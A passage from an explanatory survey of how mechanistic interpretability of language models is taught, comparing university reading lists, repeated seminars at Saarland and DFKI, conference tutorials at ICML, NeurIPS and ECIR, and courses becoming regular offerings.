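The median paper was published in 2024, a year before the course began. At Heidelberg a year earlier, the median of 27 readings was from 2023, so it was also a year old. The two lists, which come from different teachers, show no sign that readings were getting older as the field did. But researchers published many more papers in 2024 than in 2021, so even a random selection would be fairly new. Both courses were also advanced seminars, which may favour recent work.

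Repeated courses are a better test, and they give mixed results. Nine of the 18 main readings in the 2024 Saarland seminar were still main readings in 2025, according to the schedule in lacoco-lab's *Interpreting and Analyzing Neural Language Models* (2026). The seminar made ACDC and the key-value paper optional, dropped Patchscopes and added parts of ROME. At DFKI, Ostermann and al Ghussin's *Seminar* kept all 29 papers from the previous winter and added six. Two of the additions concern how well SAEs can steer a model, and their titles suggest opposite conclusions. However, it is easy to keep a paper on a list from which students choose, while the Saarland group had to fit its readings into a fixed number of classes.

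These counts come from a small, hand-picked sample of courses with public reading lists, mostly in the United States and Germany. The teachers also know each other's work. Geiger, Bau and Mor Geva, who taught the three main courses, all signed the 2025 list of open problems, and Bau was a guest lecturer at Stanford. They also assign their own research. Geva co-wrote at least six of Tel Aviv's 22 main papers, and Bau co-wrote ROME. But teachers at the same university don't necessarily choose the same papers. The two Northeastern courses, taught in the same term, share only three main readings, fewer than either shares with Tel Aviv.

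Ganguli's reading list for *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI*, a Stanford course in autumn 2025, covers both waves, from LIME and SHAP to circuits. It includes four of the six papers in the table, all except Patchscopes and the key-value paper.

### Tutorials and later courses

Conference tutorials taught the subject to researchers who would not enrol in a course. *Recent advances in interpretability of deep neural network models* (Lindsey, Alleman and colleagues, 2024) consisted of a keynote and a tutorial of almost two hours at a computational neuroscience conference in August 2024. *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* (Yao and Rai, 2025) taught newcomers at one of the largest machine-learning conferences on 14 July 2025. Yao and Rai used the beginner's roadmap from the review they had written with three colleagues as their syllabus.

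The NeurIPS tutorial *Explain AI Models*, also from 2025, covered mechanistic interpretability together with feature attribution and methods that trace a prediction to its training data. The presenters argued that all three rely on the same few techniques, such as changing something and measuring the effect. ECIR's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) was for people who work on search engines, a field where the organisers could find only a few mechanistic interpretability studies.

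Some of the courses are becoming regular offerings. Sarah Wiegreffe, Saphra's co-author, taught *CSMC848R* (2025) at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. It covered probing, patching, SAEs and circuits, as well as how training data shape a model's behaviour and whether the model's written reasoning is faithful. The university scheduled it again for autumn 2026 as *Selected Topics in Information Processing; Language Model Interpretability* (2026), still as a special-topics course. Stanford expects to repeat CS 221M in spring 2027.
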